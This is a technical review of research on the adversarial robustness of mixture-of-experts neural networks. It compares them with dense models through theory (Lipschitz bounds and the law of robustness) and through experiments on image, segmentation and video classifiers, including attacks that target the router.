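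The dense model has the smaller Lipschitz constant in the opposite extreme, where each input in one group is the negative of an input in the other and has the same target. Suppose the inputs 2 and −2 both have target 1. The experts fit them with slopes of 0.5 and −0.5. The best single slope is zero, so the dense model's Lipschitz constant is also zero. But the dense model then predicts 0 for both inputs, which is wrong both times, so a comparison at equal accuracy would exclude it.

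For cases in between, the theorem subtracts a penalty cᵢ from the length of each expert's vector:

‖w*‖² ≥ Σᵢ max(0, ‖wᵢ‖ − cᵢ)².

The penalty grows as the groups' inputs overlap more and fit less neatly into separate orthogonal subspaces. For four experts with vectors of length 1 and the same penalty c, the dense vector has length at least 2(1 − c). At c = 0.5 this lower bound is 1, which guarantees only that the dense model is no smoother than an expert.

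A complementary theorem covers groups that overlap but follow different linear rules, and guarantees the experts an advantage if the rules differ enough after adjusting for the spread of each group's inputs. Different rules alone are not sufficient. If the groups' inputs are spread identically, the dense solution is the plain average of the experts' vectors. An average cannot be longer than the longest vector in it, so the dense model is at least as smooth as the least smooth expert.

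Fixed routing also excludes the attack that matters most for a sparse model, which is changing the expert that the router selects. In the example with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), suppose the model classifies by the sign of its output. With the routing fixed, an attacker needs a perturbation of length 1 to change the label of (1, 0), compared with 0.71 for the dense model. If a router instead chooses the expert by which coordinate is larger, a perturbation just over 0.71 moves the input past (0.5, 0.5) and switches it to the second expert. The output then drops to about −0.5, so the MoE model fails at the same distance as the dense one.

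No other router could protect both inputs better, because they have opposite labels and lie only 1.41 apart. The experts' advantage in this example held only while nobody attacked the router. The theorem compares the dense model with the individual experts, but the complete MoE can be much more sensitive than any of them.

### What the number of parameters guarantees

The other argument for MoE models rests on their extra parameters and the lower bound of about √(ND/P) mentioned in the first section. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved it for N training examples with D-dimensional inputs and a class of functions with P parameters. Let σ² be the average variance of the labels that the inputs cannot explain. With high probability, every function in the class whose average squared error on the training data is at most σ² − η has

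L ≥ c · (η/σ) · √(ND/P),

where c hides constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem has three main conditions. The labels must contain some noise. A small change to the parameters must change the output only slightly at every input. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, or be a mixture of groups that do, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost all of them. High-dimensional Gaussian data have this property.

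The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L. Because the function is nearly constant on most inputs, it can match N noisy labels only by chance, with probability at most about exp(−ND/L²). A class with P parameters contains roughly exp(P) noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms. If P is much smaller than ND/L², probably none of them fits the labels. A smooth function that fits the noise therefore needs at least about ND/L² parameters.

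This is only a lower bound, so a smooth network with a narrow spike added would still satisfy the theorem. Bubeck and Sellke show that for some distributions, such as points spread evenly over a sphere, functions exist that nearly reach the bound. The bound doesn't apply to a model that stops training before it fits the noise.

In a calculation they call highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke use the result to estimate that a robust model for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained for robustness on ImageNet at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion, so the estimate suggests that adding parameters could help. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) proved a weaker bound of order √(N/P) for arbitrary data in a bounded region, so the dependence on P does not require isoperimetry.

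Puigcerver and colleagues point out that E linear experts have E times as many parameters as one linear model, which lowers the bound by a factor of √E. The orthogonal case gives the same factor, but there the gain comes from ignoring irrelevant directions rather than from the extra parameters. Each expert's vector lies entirely within its own group's subspace, so the experts together use no more independent directions than the dense model does. The gain requires the router to choose the right expert.

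The theorem also does not directly cover hard routing, where a tiny change to the router's weights can send an input near a routing boundary to a different expert and change the output by a large amount. Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026), in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, encountered this discontinuity when studying the estimation error of MoE models. They group router settings by the routing choices those settings produce on the training sample, and prove that smoothness in the parameters is not enough without some such condition. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) likewise fixes the routing pattern before it bounds the effect of changing the parameters.

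A similar step might extend Bubeck and Sellke's theorem to sparse models, but the extension would add little. A model whose output jumps has an infinite Lipschitz constant, which satisfies every lower bound.

### Equal total parameters and noisy features

In *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, Sun, Nittala and Burkholz remove the MoE model's parameter advantage by comparing it with a dense model that has the same total number of parameters. The input features are divided into blocks, and each input has a signal in one block and zeros in the others. The target is a linear function of that signal. Gaussian noise is then added to every feature, including those that should be zero. The dense model puts a weight on every feature, while each expert takes only one block as input.

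Suppose there are four equally common blocks of one feature each, the signal has variance 8, the noise has variance 1, and the target is the signal itself. A dense model with weight w on each feature has an expected squared error of

8(1 − w)² + 4w².

In the dense model's error, 8(1 − w)² comes from the signal it misses and 4w² from the noise it picks up from four features. The best weight is 2/3, which gives an error of 2.67. The correct expert picks up noise from only one feature, so its error is 8(1 − w)² + w². With less noise, the best weight rises to 8/9 and the error falls to 0.89. Sun and colleagues prove in general that the best dense linear model never has a lower error than the best experts with correct routing.

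The theory concerns random noise, but this part also applies to attacks. Each extra unit of noise variance adds 0.79 to the expert's error and 1.78 to the dense model's, which are the squared lengths of their weight vectors. The lengths themselves, 0.89 and 1.33, are the models' Lipschitz constants. As the training noise shrinks to zero, they approach 1 and 2, a ratio of 1/√4, as in Puigcerver and colleagues' orthogonal case. The two theories therefore describe the same advantage, and in both, it depends on the router choosing correctly.

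Sun and colleagues also consider a perturbation that looks like a strong signal from another block and makes the router choose that block's expert. In the same example, suppose the false signal has 1.5 times the standard deviation of a real one.

| Situation | MoE model's error | Dense model's error (equal total parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.89 | 2.67 |
| False signal, router still correct | 0.89 | 10.67 |
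| False signal, router switches expert | 23.01 | 10.67 |

The correct expert does not respond to the attacker's false signal, while the wrong expert responds only to that signal and misses the whole target. The dense model keeps at least part of the true signal. The comparison is less clear-cut in the paper's general formulas, and the researchers conclude only that the dense model may do better in certain situations.

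### Tests of the noise-filter theory

On artificial data, the results agree with the theory. In a regression task with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the MoE model's mean squared error was 0.0136 and the dense model's was 0.0203. In a classification task with two-layer nonlinear networks and milder noise, the MoE model was 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate in each of four runs. Sun and colleagues also made the blocks less distinct by adding a nuisance signal to every feature. At the strongest setting, the experts' accuracy fell from 70.3% to 65.7% and the dense classifier's fell from 60.6% to 56.6%, so the gap narrowed only slightly, from 9.7 to 9.1 points.

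Some of the MoE model's measured advantage may come from the correct routing it was given in all three tests. This routing identified the block that held the signal, information the dense model did not have.

In a test on language tasks, the researchers trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of T5-small, a small dense language model. The MoE version had a classifier for each group of activations and a trained router to choose among them. The dense baselines were three single classifiers, each with a different form of regularisation. The table gives the percentage drop in performance after the researchers added strong Gaussian noise to the activations.

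| Task | Dense classifiers | MoE classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 10.6 to 12.3 | 8.6 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 10.3 to 12.4 | 7.7 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 9.3 to 11.6 | 8.0 |
| AG News (topic of a news item) | 3.9 to 6.0 | 7.8 |

In one table, the MoE classifier lost the least on three tasks and the most on the fourth, AG News. A more detailed table in the same paper gives very different figures for the same noise level. In that table, one dense classifier lost 31.7 points on AG News and various MoE versions lost 25.8 to 26.9, which reverses the result for that task. The effect on the other three tasks has the same direction in both tables, but its size is uncertain.

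Another experiment compared sparse and dense models with the same weights, which makes the comparison particularly close. Sun and colleagues divided the feed-forward layers of the larger T5-base into 96 experts. With only 40 of them running, the model classified film reviews containing swapped words or typing errors more accurately than the original dense version.

The largest gap is between two image models with similar clean accuracy, 84.8% for the MoE model and 84.3% for the dense one. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, the MoE model scored 59.7% and the dense model scored 46.6%. However, the MoE model used images 384 pixels wide and the dense model used images 224 pixels wide, and their training recipes also differed. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

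### Which assumptions hold in real models

Correct routing is a reasonable assumption for mild random noise. *L2R* (2026) reports that an ordinary linear router kept the same top expert 97% of the time after Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 disturbed its inputs. The figure was 67% for a router that first compressed its inputs and then used unbounded scores. The assumption fails against an attacker, since attacks changed many of the router's choices in Puigcerver and colleagues' own image experiments.

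Real data are also less modular than the theory requires. Sun and colleagues sorted the features and tokens of Llama-2-7B, a dense language model, to reveal any blocks in its activations, and found approximate ones. The blocks were clearer after the researchers deleted the smallest 40% or 70% of the activations, and clearer in early layers than in later ones.

The theory is too favourable to experts because it covers only linear models. A linear expert that ignores a direction ignores it for every input, whereas a nonlinear one may ignore it near its training data and respond steeply elsewhere. The theory also underestimates the dense baseline, since a linear model must apply the same weights to every input. A deep dense network can learn to switch off units that are irrelevant to the current input, and so filter some of the noise without a router.

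The smooth gate is the hardest assumption to relax. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives a certified radius from similar expert and router terms. It also assumes that the gate weights have finite Lipschitz constants, although its experiments use top-1 routing. With hard routing, the router term is infinite wherever the router is tied between two experts whose outputs differ. How much the outputs differ there depends on what the experts learned in training, which none of these theorems predicts.

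## Do ordinarily trained image models with experts resist attack better?

In the main experiment on this question, an MoE model made fewer errors under attack than a smaller dense model, but about as many as a larger dense model with similar clean accuracy. Its advantage therefore depends heavily on which dense model it is compared with. Puigcerver and colleagues trained all their models on the same data with the same recipe, so differences in data or recipe can't explain the results.

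### ViT against V-MoE

The basic dense model was ViT-B/32, a vision transformer whose tokens are patches of 32 by 32 pixels. V-MoE-B/32 has the same backbone, but every second feed-forward layer is an MoE layer with 32 experts, two of which run per token. The researchers first trained both models on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of images that can have several labels each, and then on ImageNet. They also trained a larger dense model, ViT-B++/32, sized to match the accuracy of V-MoE-B/32, and MoE models with fewer experts.

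In the table, compute is in billions of arithmetic operations per image. JFT precision is the share of images for which the model's first guess is a correct label.

| Model | Compute | Active parameters | Total parameters | JFT precision, clean | ImageNet error, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (dense) | 8.9 | 102 million | 102 million | 39.3% | 19.3% |
| V-MoE, 2 of 2 experts | 12.1 | 131 million | 131 million | 40.5% | 18.9% |
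| V-MoE, 2 of 4 | 12.2 | 131 million | 187 million | 41.4% | 18.7% |
| V-MoE, 2 of 8 | 12.2 | 131 million | 301 million | 42.7% | 18.0% |
| V-MoE, 2 of 16 | 12.3 | 131 million | 527 million | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| V-MoE, 2 of 32 | 12.4 | 131 million | 981 million | 43.5% | 17.8% |
| ViT-B++/32 (dense) | 17.9 | 194 million | 194 million | 42.9% | 17.2% |

Puigcerver and colleagues attacked the models after each training stage with 40 steps of PGD under an ℓ∞ limit of ε. The 32-expert model had lower error than ViT-B/32 over a wide range of ε, even though the attacks changed many of its routing decisions. ViT-B++/32 roughly matched the 32-expert model.

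The small PGD steps described in the first section might have made this attack too weak. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 100 steps of AutoPGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adapts its step size. AutoPGD was slightly more effective against every model, but the models ranked in the same order. It also follows gradients, so it is no better than PGD at targeting the jump between two experts.

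They also tried to push some experts past their capacity with an attack that maximised the load-balancing losses together with the classification loss. This gave the attacker no significant advantage.

### Which dense model did it beat?

Puigcerver and colleagues conclude that MoE models are more robust than dense models that use the same amount of compute. However, their 32-expert model uses 39% more compute per image than ViT-B/32. Nearly all the difference comes from running a second expert, since the model with only two experts uses 12.1 billion operations and the other 30 experts add only 0.3 billion.

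ViT-B/32 is thus a baseline the size of a single expert path, the easiest of the four kinds to beat. None of the ordinary dense models matches the MoE model's compute. Interpolating between the two they trained suggests that a dense model using 12.4 billion operations would have a clean ImageNet error of about 18.4%. On that estimate, the extra compute accounts for more than half of the MoE model's 1.5-point lead in clean accuracy.

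The V-MoE with two experts is the closest match in compute to the sparse models. It runs both experts on every token, so its router only weights their outputs and never selects between them. On JFT, robustness improved as the number of experts rose from two to 16, and the curves for 16 and 32 largely overlapped. At nearly equal compute, the sparse models therefore resisted attack better than a model that uses all its weights, and their clean precision was up to three points higher.

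After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the gain from further experts disappeared, and all the models with more than two experts had about the same accuracy under attack, although their total parameters ranged from 187 million to 981 million. This is weak support for the argument, based on Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, that storing more parameters should make a model more robust. A small gain could have gone unnoticed, because the researchers report these results as curves without error bars. They also did not train a dense model with 981 million parameters to compare with the largest sparse model at equal total parameters.

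### How much of the lead is clean accuracy?

Higher clean accuracy alone could give a model with experts a lead under attack. Puigcerver and colleagues found that PGD at ε = 0.001 cut the precision of the dense ViT-B/32 on JFT from 39.3% to 25.6%, so the model kept 65% of its clean precision. (AutoPGD cut it to 24.3%.) If the 32-expert model also kept 65%, its precision would fall from 43.5% to 28.3%, 2.7 points above the dense model's. Only a larger lead would be evidence that the experts improve robustness by more than higher clean accuracy explains.

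The larger dense model is a more direct test because its clean accuracy is close to the MoE model's, slightly lower on JFT and slightly higher on ImageNet. Its errors under attack were also roughly the same. The experts therefore seem to have improved accuracy with less computation, and robustness improved along with accuracy. Hard routing did not cancel that benefit under these attacks, although in theory an attack could do a lot of damage at a routing boundary.

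Adversarial fine-tuning had similar results. After ordinary pre-training, the researchers fine-tuned ViT-B/32 and the 32-expert model on ImageNet images altered by ten steps of PGD with ε = 8/255. Clean error rose by about 32 points for each, to 51.7% for the dense model and 49.8% for the MoE model. Both models withstood large perturbations better than before, and the MoE model again had the lower error over a wide range of ε. However, its error was already 1.9 points lower on clean images, and this time the researchers had no larger dense model with which to test whether the MoE model would still do better at equal accuracy.

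### Natural corruptions

Before anyone attacked these models, Allingham, Wenzel and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles*, tested the same family on difficult images that no attacker had designed for a particular model. They used ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. Their V-MoE models ran one of 32 experts per token, so they used about as much compute as the dense ViT of the same size. The results are averages over five or eight training runs.

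In the table, B, L and H stand for base, large and huge models, and the number after each letter is the patch size in pixels. The other figures are the MoE model's lead in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Size | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| L/32 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| L/16 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| H/14 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

At size B/32, the MoE model's lead on corrupted images is too large to be explained by clean accuracy. The MoE model kept 79% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet-C, while the dense model kept 76%. At the largest size, the two models did equally well on ImageNet-C, but the dense model did better on ImageNet-A. Allingham and colleagues note that the MoE advantage under such distribution shifts becomes less consistent as models grow.

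Whether MoE models are more robust also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, the B/32 MoE model had an error of 11.1% and the dense model 9.0%, although the MoE model was slightly better on clean images. At size L/16, the MoE model had the lower error, 6.3% compared with 7.5%. Puigcerver and colleagues cite this work as showing that MoE models are more robust to natural changes, but that summary fits the smaller ImageNet models better than the results as a whole.

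Averages over a test set can also hide abrupt changes for individual pictures. Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Routers Against Input Perturbations for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Vision Transformers*, tested a V-MoE model on a photograph of an orangutan while gradually adding random noise. At a certain noise level, the router switched to a different expert and the model's probability for the correct class changed suddenly.

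To make such changes rarer, Kada and colleagues added a training loss that compares the router's outputs for matching patches in two altered copies of the same image. The loss rewards the router for choosing the same experts in both copies while still using all the experts across the dataset. Sudden changes became less frequent, and accuracy rose by 0.43 percentage points on ImageNet and 0.89 on CIFAR-100. This suggests that unstable routing lowers accuracy somewhat even without an attacker, although the loss also makes the router more decisive, which may explain part of the gain. They measured the improvement against an ordinary V-MoE, so it does not show how either model compares with a dense one.

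### When experts do not improve accuracy

If V-MoE is robust mainly because it is accurate, we should expect models whose experts don't improve accuracy to be less robust. *When Does Sparse MoE Help in Vision?* (Sun, Harn and colleagues, 2026) examines when experts improve accuracy, using clean images and mostly small convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture instead of treating patches as tokens.

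The share of the model's compute that went through the experts made a large difference. On CIFAR-10, with eight experts and one chosen per image, the MoE model was 2.2 points less accurate than the dense baseline when that share was 5.5% and 4.8 points more accurate when it was 83%. The trend between these extremes was upward but uneven, with a lead of 1.9 points at 49% and 1.1 points at 55%. The researchers raised the share by enlarging the experts, so some of the gain may come from the experts' size. On ImageNet, even with a large share, the MoE model beat the dense one only if it ran at least two experts per input.

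The V-MoE in Puigcerver and colleagues' experiment meets both conditions. It runs two experts per token. The second adds about 3.2 billion operations, so the two together account for roughly half of the model's compute. Its advantage may therefore not carry over to networks that use experts for only a small part of their computation. In *Robust Experts*, for example, residual networks (a common convolutional design) trained normally on CIFAR-100 gained little or no robustness from MoE layers.

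### Whole networks as experts

Some MoE models combine complete networks instead of parts of a layer. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation*, Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner (2024) attacked models that assign a class to every pixel of a traffic scene. Each model had two experts, one trained on urban scenes and the other on highway scenes. A small gating network then learned to weight their predictions, using either one weight per expert or a separate weight for each class.

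Both experts run on every image and a softmax sets their weights, so these models are not sparse and have no routing boundaries. Comparing them with a dense model tests whether combining specialists helps, which is only part of the case for sparse models. The dense baseline was one network with the same architecture as a single expert, trained on both kinds of scene, so the MoE model used about twice as much compute.

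The researchers measured accuracy as mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions for each class divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes. They used three attacks with ε = 0.05. FGSM takes a single gradient step, PGD-10 takes ten steps for each image, and universal PGD computes one pattern to add to every image. The table gives scores out of 100 for two network designs and, for each design, includes the MoE version that scored highest under PGD-10.

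| Model | No attack | FGSM | PGD-10 | Universal PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRRN, single network | 50.3 | 5.4 | 0.35 | 6.0 |
| FRRN, MoE | 50.0 | 6.2 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| DeepLabv3+, single network | 39.4 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| DeepLabv3+, MoE | 44.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that MoE models are more robust in most cases. They tested eight MoE versions across two designs. All eight beat the single network under PGD-10 and six did under FGSM, but none did under universal PGD. The PGD-10 scores are so low that no version would be usable under that attack.

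The DeepLabv3+ baseline may also have been weak. Without an attack, it scored 39.4 on the combined test set, while the urban expert alone scored 42.5 despite being trained on half as many images.

The results for the DeepLabv3+ MoE model also show that PGD-10 was too weak a test. An attacker who can choose a new perturbation for each image could always use the universal pattern, so a good per-image attack should do at least as much damage. But the model scored 2.8 under PGD-10 and only 1.1 under the universal pattern. Judged by the more damaging of the two attacks, the MoE model scores 1.1 and the single network 1.0, so the MoE model's lead under PGD-10 almost disappears.

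## When an attack changes the chosen experts, does the prediction suffer?

Changing the chosen experts often doesn't hurt the prediction. One vision transformer kept its lead over a dense model even though attacks changed many of its routing decisions. In one convolutional model, most successful attacks didn't change which experts were chosen. However, an attack aimed at both the router and the prediction did much more damage to a video model than standard attacks did.

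A perturbation changes the input to both the router and the experts, so we can't tell from a wrong label alone which of them failed. The router may have switched to experts that handle the image badly, or the original experts may have failed on the altered image, as a dense network might. Both can also happen at once, and then the switch may not have mattered because the original experts would have failed anyway.

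### How many choices an attack changes

Puigcerver and colleagues recorded which experts V-MoE chose for each image patch before and after an attack. For each patch, they divided the number of experts chosen both times by the number chosen at least once. They averaged this ratio over all patches and subtracted the result from 1 to get the rate of routing changes. V-MoE runs two experts per patch, so a patch contributes 0 if both experts stay the same, 2/3 if one changes and 1 if both change.

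In the first MoE layer, this rate peaked near 0.2 under PGD and around 0.5 under AutoPGD. If each affected patch lost exactly one expert, PGD changed the routing of about 30% of patches and AutoPGD about 75%. Yet AutoPGD was only slightly more damaging than PGD, and under both attacks V-MoE had a lower error than ViT-B/32, the dense baseline the size of a single expert path. The peaks can't be matched to a single accuracy figure, because they are the highest rates at any ε and may come from perturbations at which most predictions were already wrong.

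Puigcerver and colleagues suggest that experts give similar outputs for inputs near the boundary between them. This fits the theory, in which the router adds no fragility where the tied experts agree. Further from the boundary, the experts must differ, or V-MoE would be no more accurate than a dense model.

They inferred this similarity from accuracy and did not compare the experts' outputs directly, so other explanations are possible. A single switch may have little effect because it normally replaces the expert with the smaller gate weight, and because the label depends on 144 patches. V-MoE also started out more accurate than ViT-B/32, so it could lose some accuracy to switching and still be the more accurate model. Experts also disagree at some boundaries, as they did for the orangutan photograph that Kada and colleagues tested.

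The failed attack on V-MoE's load balancing was a mild test. Puigcerver and colleagues gave each of the two balancing losses the same weight as in training, 0.005. One of these losses is the squared coefficient of variation of the experts' total gate weights, which reaches 31 if one of 32 experts receives all the weight. Even that would add only about 0.16 per layer to the attacker's objective, so the classification loss probably determined nearly every step of the attack. An attacker who gave the balancing losses more weight might have pushed some experts past their capacity.

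### Successful attacks that change no expert

*Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorted attacks by whether they changed the routing, the prediction or both. The researchers converted a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, into an MoE model. In each MoE layer, a router chose between two experts, each made of half the layer's channels. They adversarially trained only the routers, keeping the other weights from ordinary training. They then attacked the model on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 50-step PGD, and counted the routing as unchanged only if every router chose the same expert as it had without the attack.

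| | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing unchanged | 31.7% | 44.5% | 76.3% |
| Routing changed | 5.9% | 17.8% | 23.7% |
| Total | 37.6% | 62.4% | 100% |

Chen and colleagues report that the routing withstood 76.27% of attacks, that 31.74% of attacks changed neither the routing nor the prediction, and that the model's robust accuracy was 37.64%. The other figures follow by subtraction. Some of the wrong predictions are probably for images that the model misclassified even without an attack.

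In 71% of the attacks that ended in a wrong prediction, the chosen experts stayed the same. An attacker could therefore usually fool this model in the same way as a dense one. Predictions were wrong in 75% of cases when the routing changed and 58% when it didn't, but this doesn't prove that the routing changes caused the extra errors, because an image that is hard to classify may also be hard to route.

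Training the routers still had a large effect. Before the researchers trained them, the same model had a robust accuracy of 0% with identical expert weights. Some of the gain may come from routers learning to choose less fragile paths, rather than from making the same choice under attack. After router training, the model's robust accuracy was still ten points below the 47.68% of an adversarially trained dense network the size of a single expert path.

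When Chen and colleagues then trained the experts too, the predictions became more robust but the routing became less stable. The share of routing decisions that an attack leaves unchanged is therefore a poor substitute for robust accuracy.

### Attacks aimed at the router

*Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents attacks designed to change the routing, which standard PGD changes only as a side effect. The model classified video clips from UCF-101, a dataset of 101 human actions. It had four experts, each a complete video network, and a router that chose one expert per clip. After ordinary adversarial training, it classified about 50% of unaltered clips correctly.

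| Attack | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 14/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the router | 42.2% | 39.3% |
| Specialised attack on the router | 18.1% | 15.8% |
| PGD on the experts | 32.0% | 23.0% |
| PGD on the whole model | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| Specialised attack on the whole model | 15.1% | 11.1% |
| Joint attack on the router and the whole model | 5.0% | 2.5% |

At ε = 8/255, the specialised attack lowered robust accuracy by 24 points more than PGD, which alone had made the router look fairly safe. The specialised attack favours perturbations that change the router's output a lot for their size, and it adjusts its steps separately for each video frame. It also steers the clip towards the expert that the router originally ranked last, which the researchers guessed would be the weakest for that clip. This steering contributed only about five of the 24 points, so most of the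 gain came from a better search for perturbations.

PGD on the router also gained less than three points when ε rose from 8/255 to 14/255. The search probably got stuck, since a much larger perturbation budget should have helped it more, so its failure is only weak evidence that the router is robust.

At ε = 8/255, the specialised router attack did more damage than ordinary PGD on the whole model, and at 14/255 it did nearly as much, even though its objective never used the clip's correct label. We can't attribute all of this damage to switching experts, because the experts also receive the perturbed clip and may process it incorrectly. The joint attack is stronger evidence that switching hurts the prediction. Adding the router objective to the specialised whole-model attack reduced robust accuracy from 15.1% to 7.0%, and steering the router towards the lowest-ranked expert reduced it to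 5.0%.

Switching experts mattered more in the video model than it seemed to in V-MoE, possibly because the video model chooses one complete network per clip, so a switch replaces the entire computation that produces the label. In V-MoE, a second expert, a residual connection and many other patches can reduce the effect of a switch.

Wang and colleagues also trained a dense video network that used 2.6 times the MoE model's compute per clip. The dense network was 5.3 points more accurate on unaltered clips and 5.6 points more accurate under PGD at ε = 8/255, so there was little sign under PGD that routing made the MoE model more fragile. But the joint attack reduced the MoE model's accuracy to 6.2%, while the most damaging of four standard attacks reduced the dense network's to 23.3%. This 17-point gap probably overstates the harm from routing, because the researchers don't report the dense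 network's accuracy under their improved search, which might have lowered it too.

Their defence repeats three steps. It trains the router to keep its output steady under attack, trains the experts that receive each clip when an attack changes the routing, and then trains the whole model together. Robust accuracy under the joint attack rose to 34.0%. Under the router attack it was 51.9%, close to the defended model's clean accuracy of 54.3%. The defence used the same family of attacks in training, so an attack designed against the defended model might do better. Accuracy was 34.3% under AutoAttack, which searches without gradients as well as with them, so it is less likely that the defence only made the gradients useless to an attacker.

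### Why a standard attack can miss a damaging switch

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients fail to lead an attacker to harmful perturbations that exist within the limit. A gradient-based attack then makes the model look robust when it isn't. Top-k routing can cause this because the choice of experts stays constant until it suddenly changes.

For example, suppose an attacker can move a one-dimensional input x from 0 to anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The chosen expert gives the correct class a lead of 2 + 5x over the highest-scoring other class. At x = 0.05, the router switches to another expert, which gives the correct class a lead of −1 and so misclassifies the input. The first expert's lead shrinks as x decreases, so PGD follows the gradient left to −0.1. The lead there is still 1.5, so the input counts as robust, even though moving right to 0.06 would have caused an error.

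Researchers usually encounter the missing gradient as a training problem. In *Teacher-Guided Routing for Sparse Vision Mixture-of-Experts*, Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues (2026) say that the router receives informative gradients only through the selected experts. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes this as the conventional approximation and contrasts it with a straight-through method, which computes gradients as if the selection step changed nothing, so that every expert's routing weight receives one. An attacker could use the same method, but these gradients are approximate and may point in the wrong direction.

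An attacker can get a gradient through some routers. V-MoE applies the softmax to all its experts before selecting two, so the attacker can see how a perturbation changes the gate weights of those two. But the gradient contains no information about what an unselected expert would output.

Zhang and colleagues' result looks like a severe case of masking. Their CIFAR-10 model had four complete ResNet-18 networks as experts and chose one per image. After training without attacks, it still classified 52.5% of images correctly under 50 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. This is implausibly high for a model with no defence, and Chen and colleagues' MoE network, also trained without attacks, scored 0%. AutoAttack reduced Zhang and colleagues' figure to 14.3%, and PGD reduced it to 3.1% when they computed the perturbations with the gate weights held at their clean values. Standard PGD had therefore overstated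 the model's robust accuracy by at least 49 points.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that selecting a single expert may cause gradient-based attacks to fail. They computed the perturbation on a smoothed model that averages all the experts' outputs, but accuracy under this attack was still 46.0%. The missing gradient at the boundary is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. PGD may also waste steps when the router switches experts partway through, because a perturbation that was starting to fool one expert then has to fool another. Holding the gate weights fixed would avoid this.

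Masking was much less apparent in Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained models. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by 4.1 to 6.6 points for dense models, whether full-sized or the size of a single expert path. The drop was 5.1 to 6.4 points for MoE models trained in the same way, and 4.7 to 9.8 points for those trained with the researchers' MoE-specific method. PGD may have missed slightly more in the specially trained models, but all these drops were far smaller than the 38-point drop AutoAttack caused in Zhang and colleagues' ordinarily trained model. However, a small gap between PGD and AutoAttack does not rule out masking, because AutoAttack doesn't target the router either. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it left the undefended video model at 21.4% accuracy, about 15 points higher than the joint attack did.

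### Attacking with the routing frozen

To find out how much switching experts contributes to the attack's success, a researcher could attack the same model twice at the same ε. In the frozen run, every layer keeps the experts it chose for the clean image, during both the attack and the scoring. In the free run, the router responds to the perturbation as usual. The frozen model has no routing jumps, so PGD should work about as well on it as on a dense network.

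If an image is classified correctly in the frozen run but misclassified in the free run, a switch of experts probably caused the error. In the reverse case, the switch may have prevented the error, or the free attack may have missed a perturbation that works. Running the frozen attack's perturbed image through the free model distinguishes the two. If the free model also misclassifies that image, the free attack missed a working perturbation.

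Zhang and colleagues came closest to this control. They computed perturbations with the gate weights fixed at their clean values, but let the router recompute the weights when they scored the attacks. The table compares these attacks with attacks on the whole model, with the gate weights free to change, and on the router alone. All the attacks used PGD, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The experts used on TinyImageNet were small vision transformers.

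| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Attack on the whole model | Attack with gate weights held fixed | Attack on the router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.1% | 52.5% | 3.1% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 79.1% | 53.7% | 73.9% | 78.9% |
| TinyImageNet, ordinary | 82.1% | 34.5% | 29.2% | 59.0% |
| TinyImageNet, adversarial | 70.8% | 50.9% | 42.1% | 83.8% |

For the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model, switching experts could have added little damage, because attacks computed without it already succeeded on 97% of images. After adversarial training, the attack computed with fixed gate weights was 20 points less damaging than the attack on the whole model. The remaining weakness may have been mostly in the switching. Alternatively, the perturbations may have fooled the original expert but also caused the router to switch to one that classified the image correctly. Scoring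 the same perturbations with the routing frozen would distinguish these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that score.

The adversarially trained TinyImageNet model shows no such reversal. We should be cautious about that row, though, because an attack on the router apparently raised accuracy from 70.8% to 83.8%, which is hard to explain. In any row, the model's true robust accuracy is at most the lowest of the three attack scores.

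*Robust Experts* reports a cruder version of the control, which removes the router and sends every CIFAR-100 image to the same expert. The researchers tested adversarially trained MoE versions of ResNet-18. With one of the two balancing losses they tried, some single experts used this way were more robust under PGD than the complete model in three of the five models. Their accuracy under attack was about 25% with 4 or 16 experts in the layer and 22% with 32, up to 7.5 points above the dense ResNet-18, which is the size of a single expert path.

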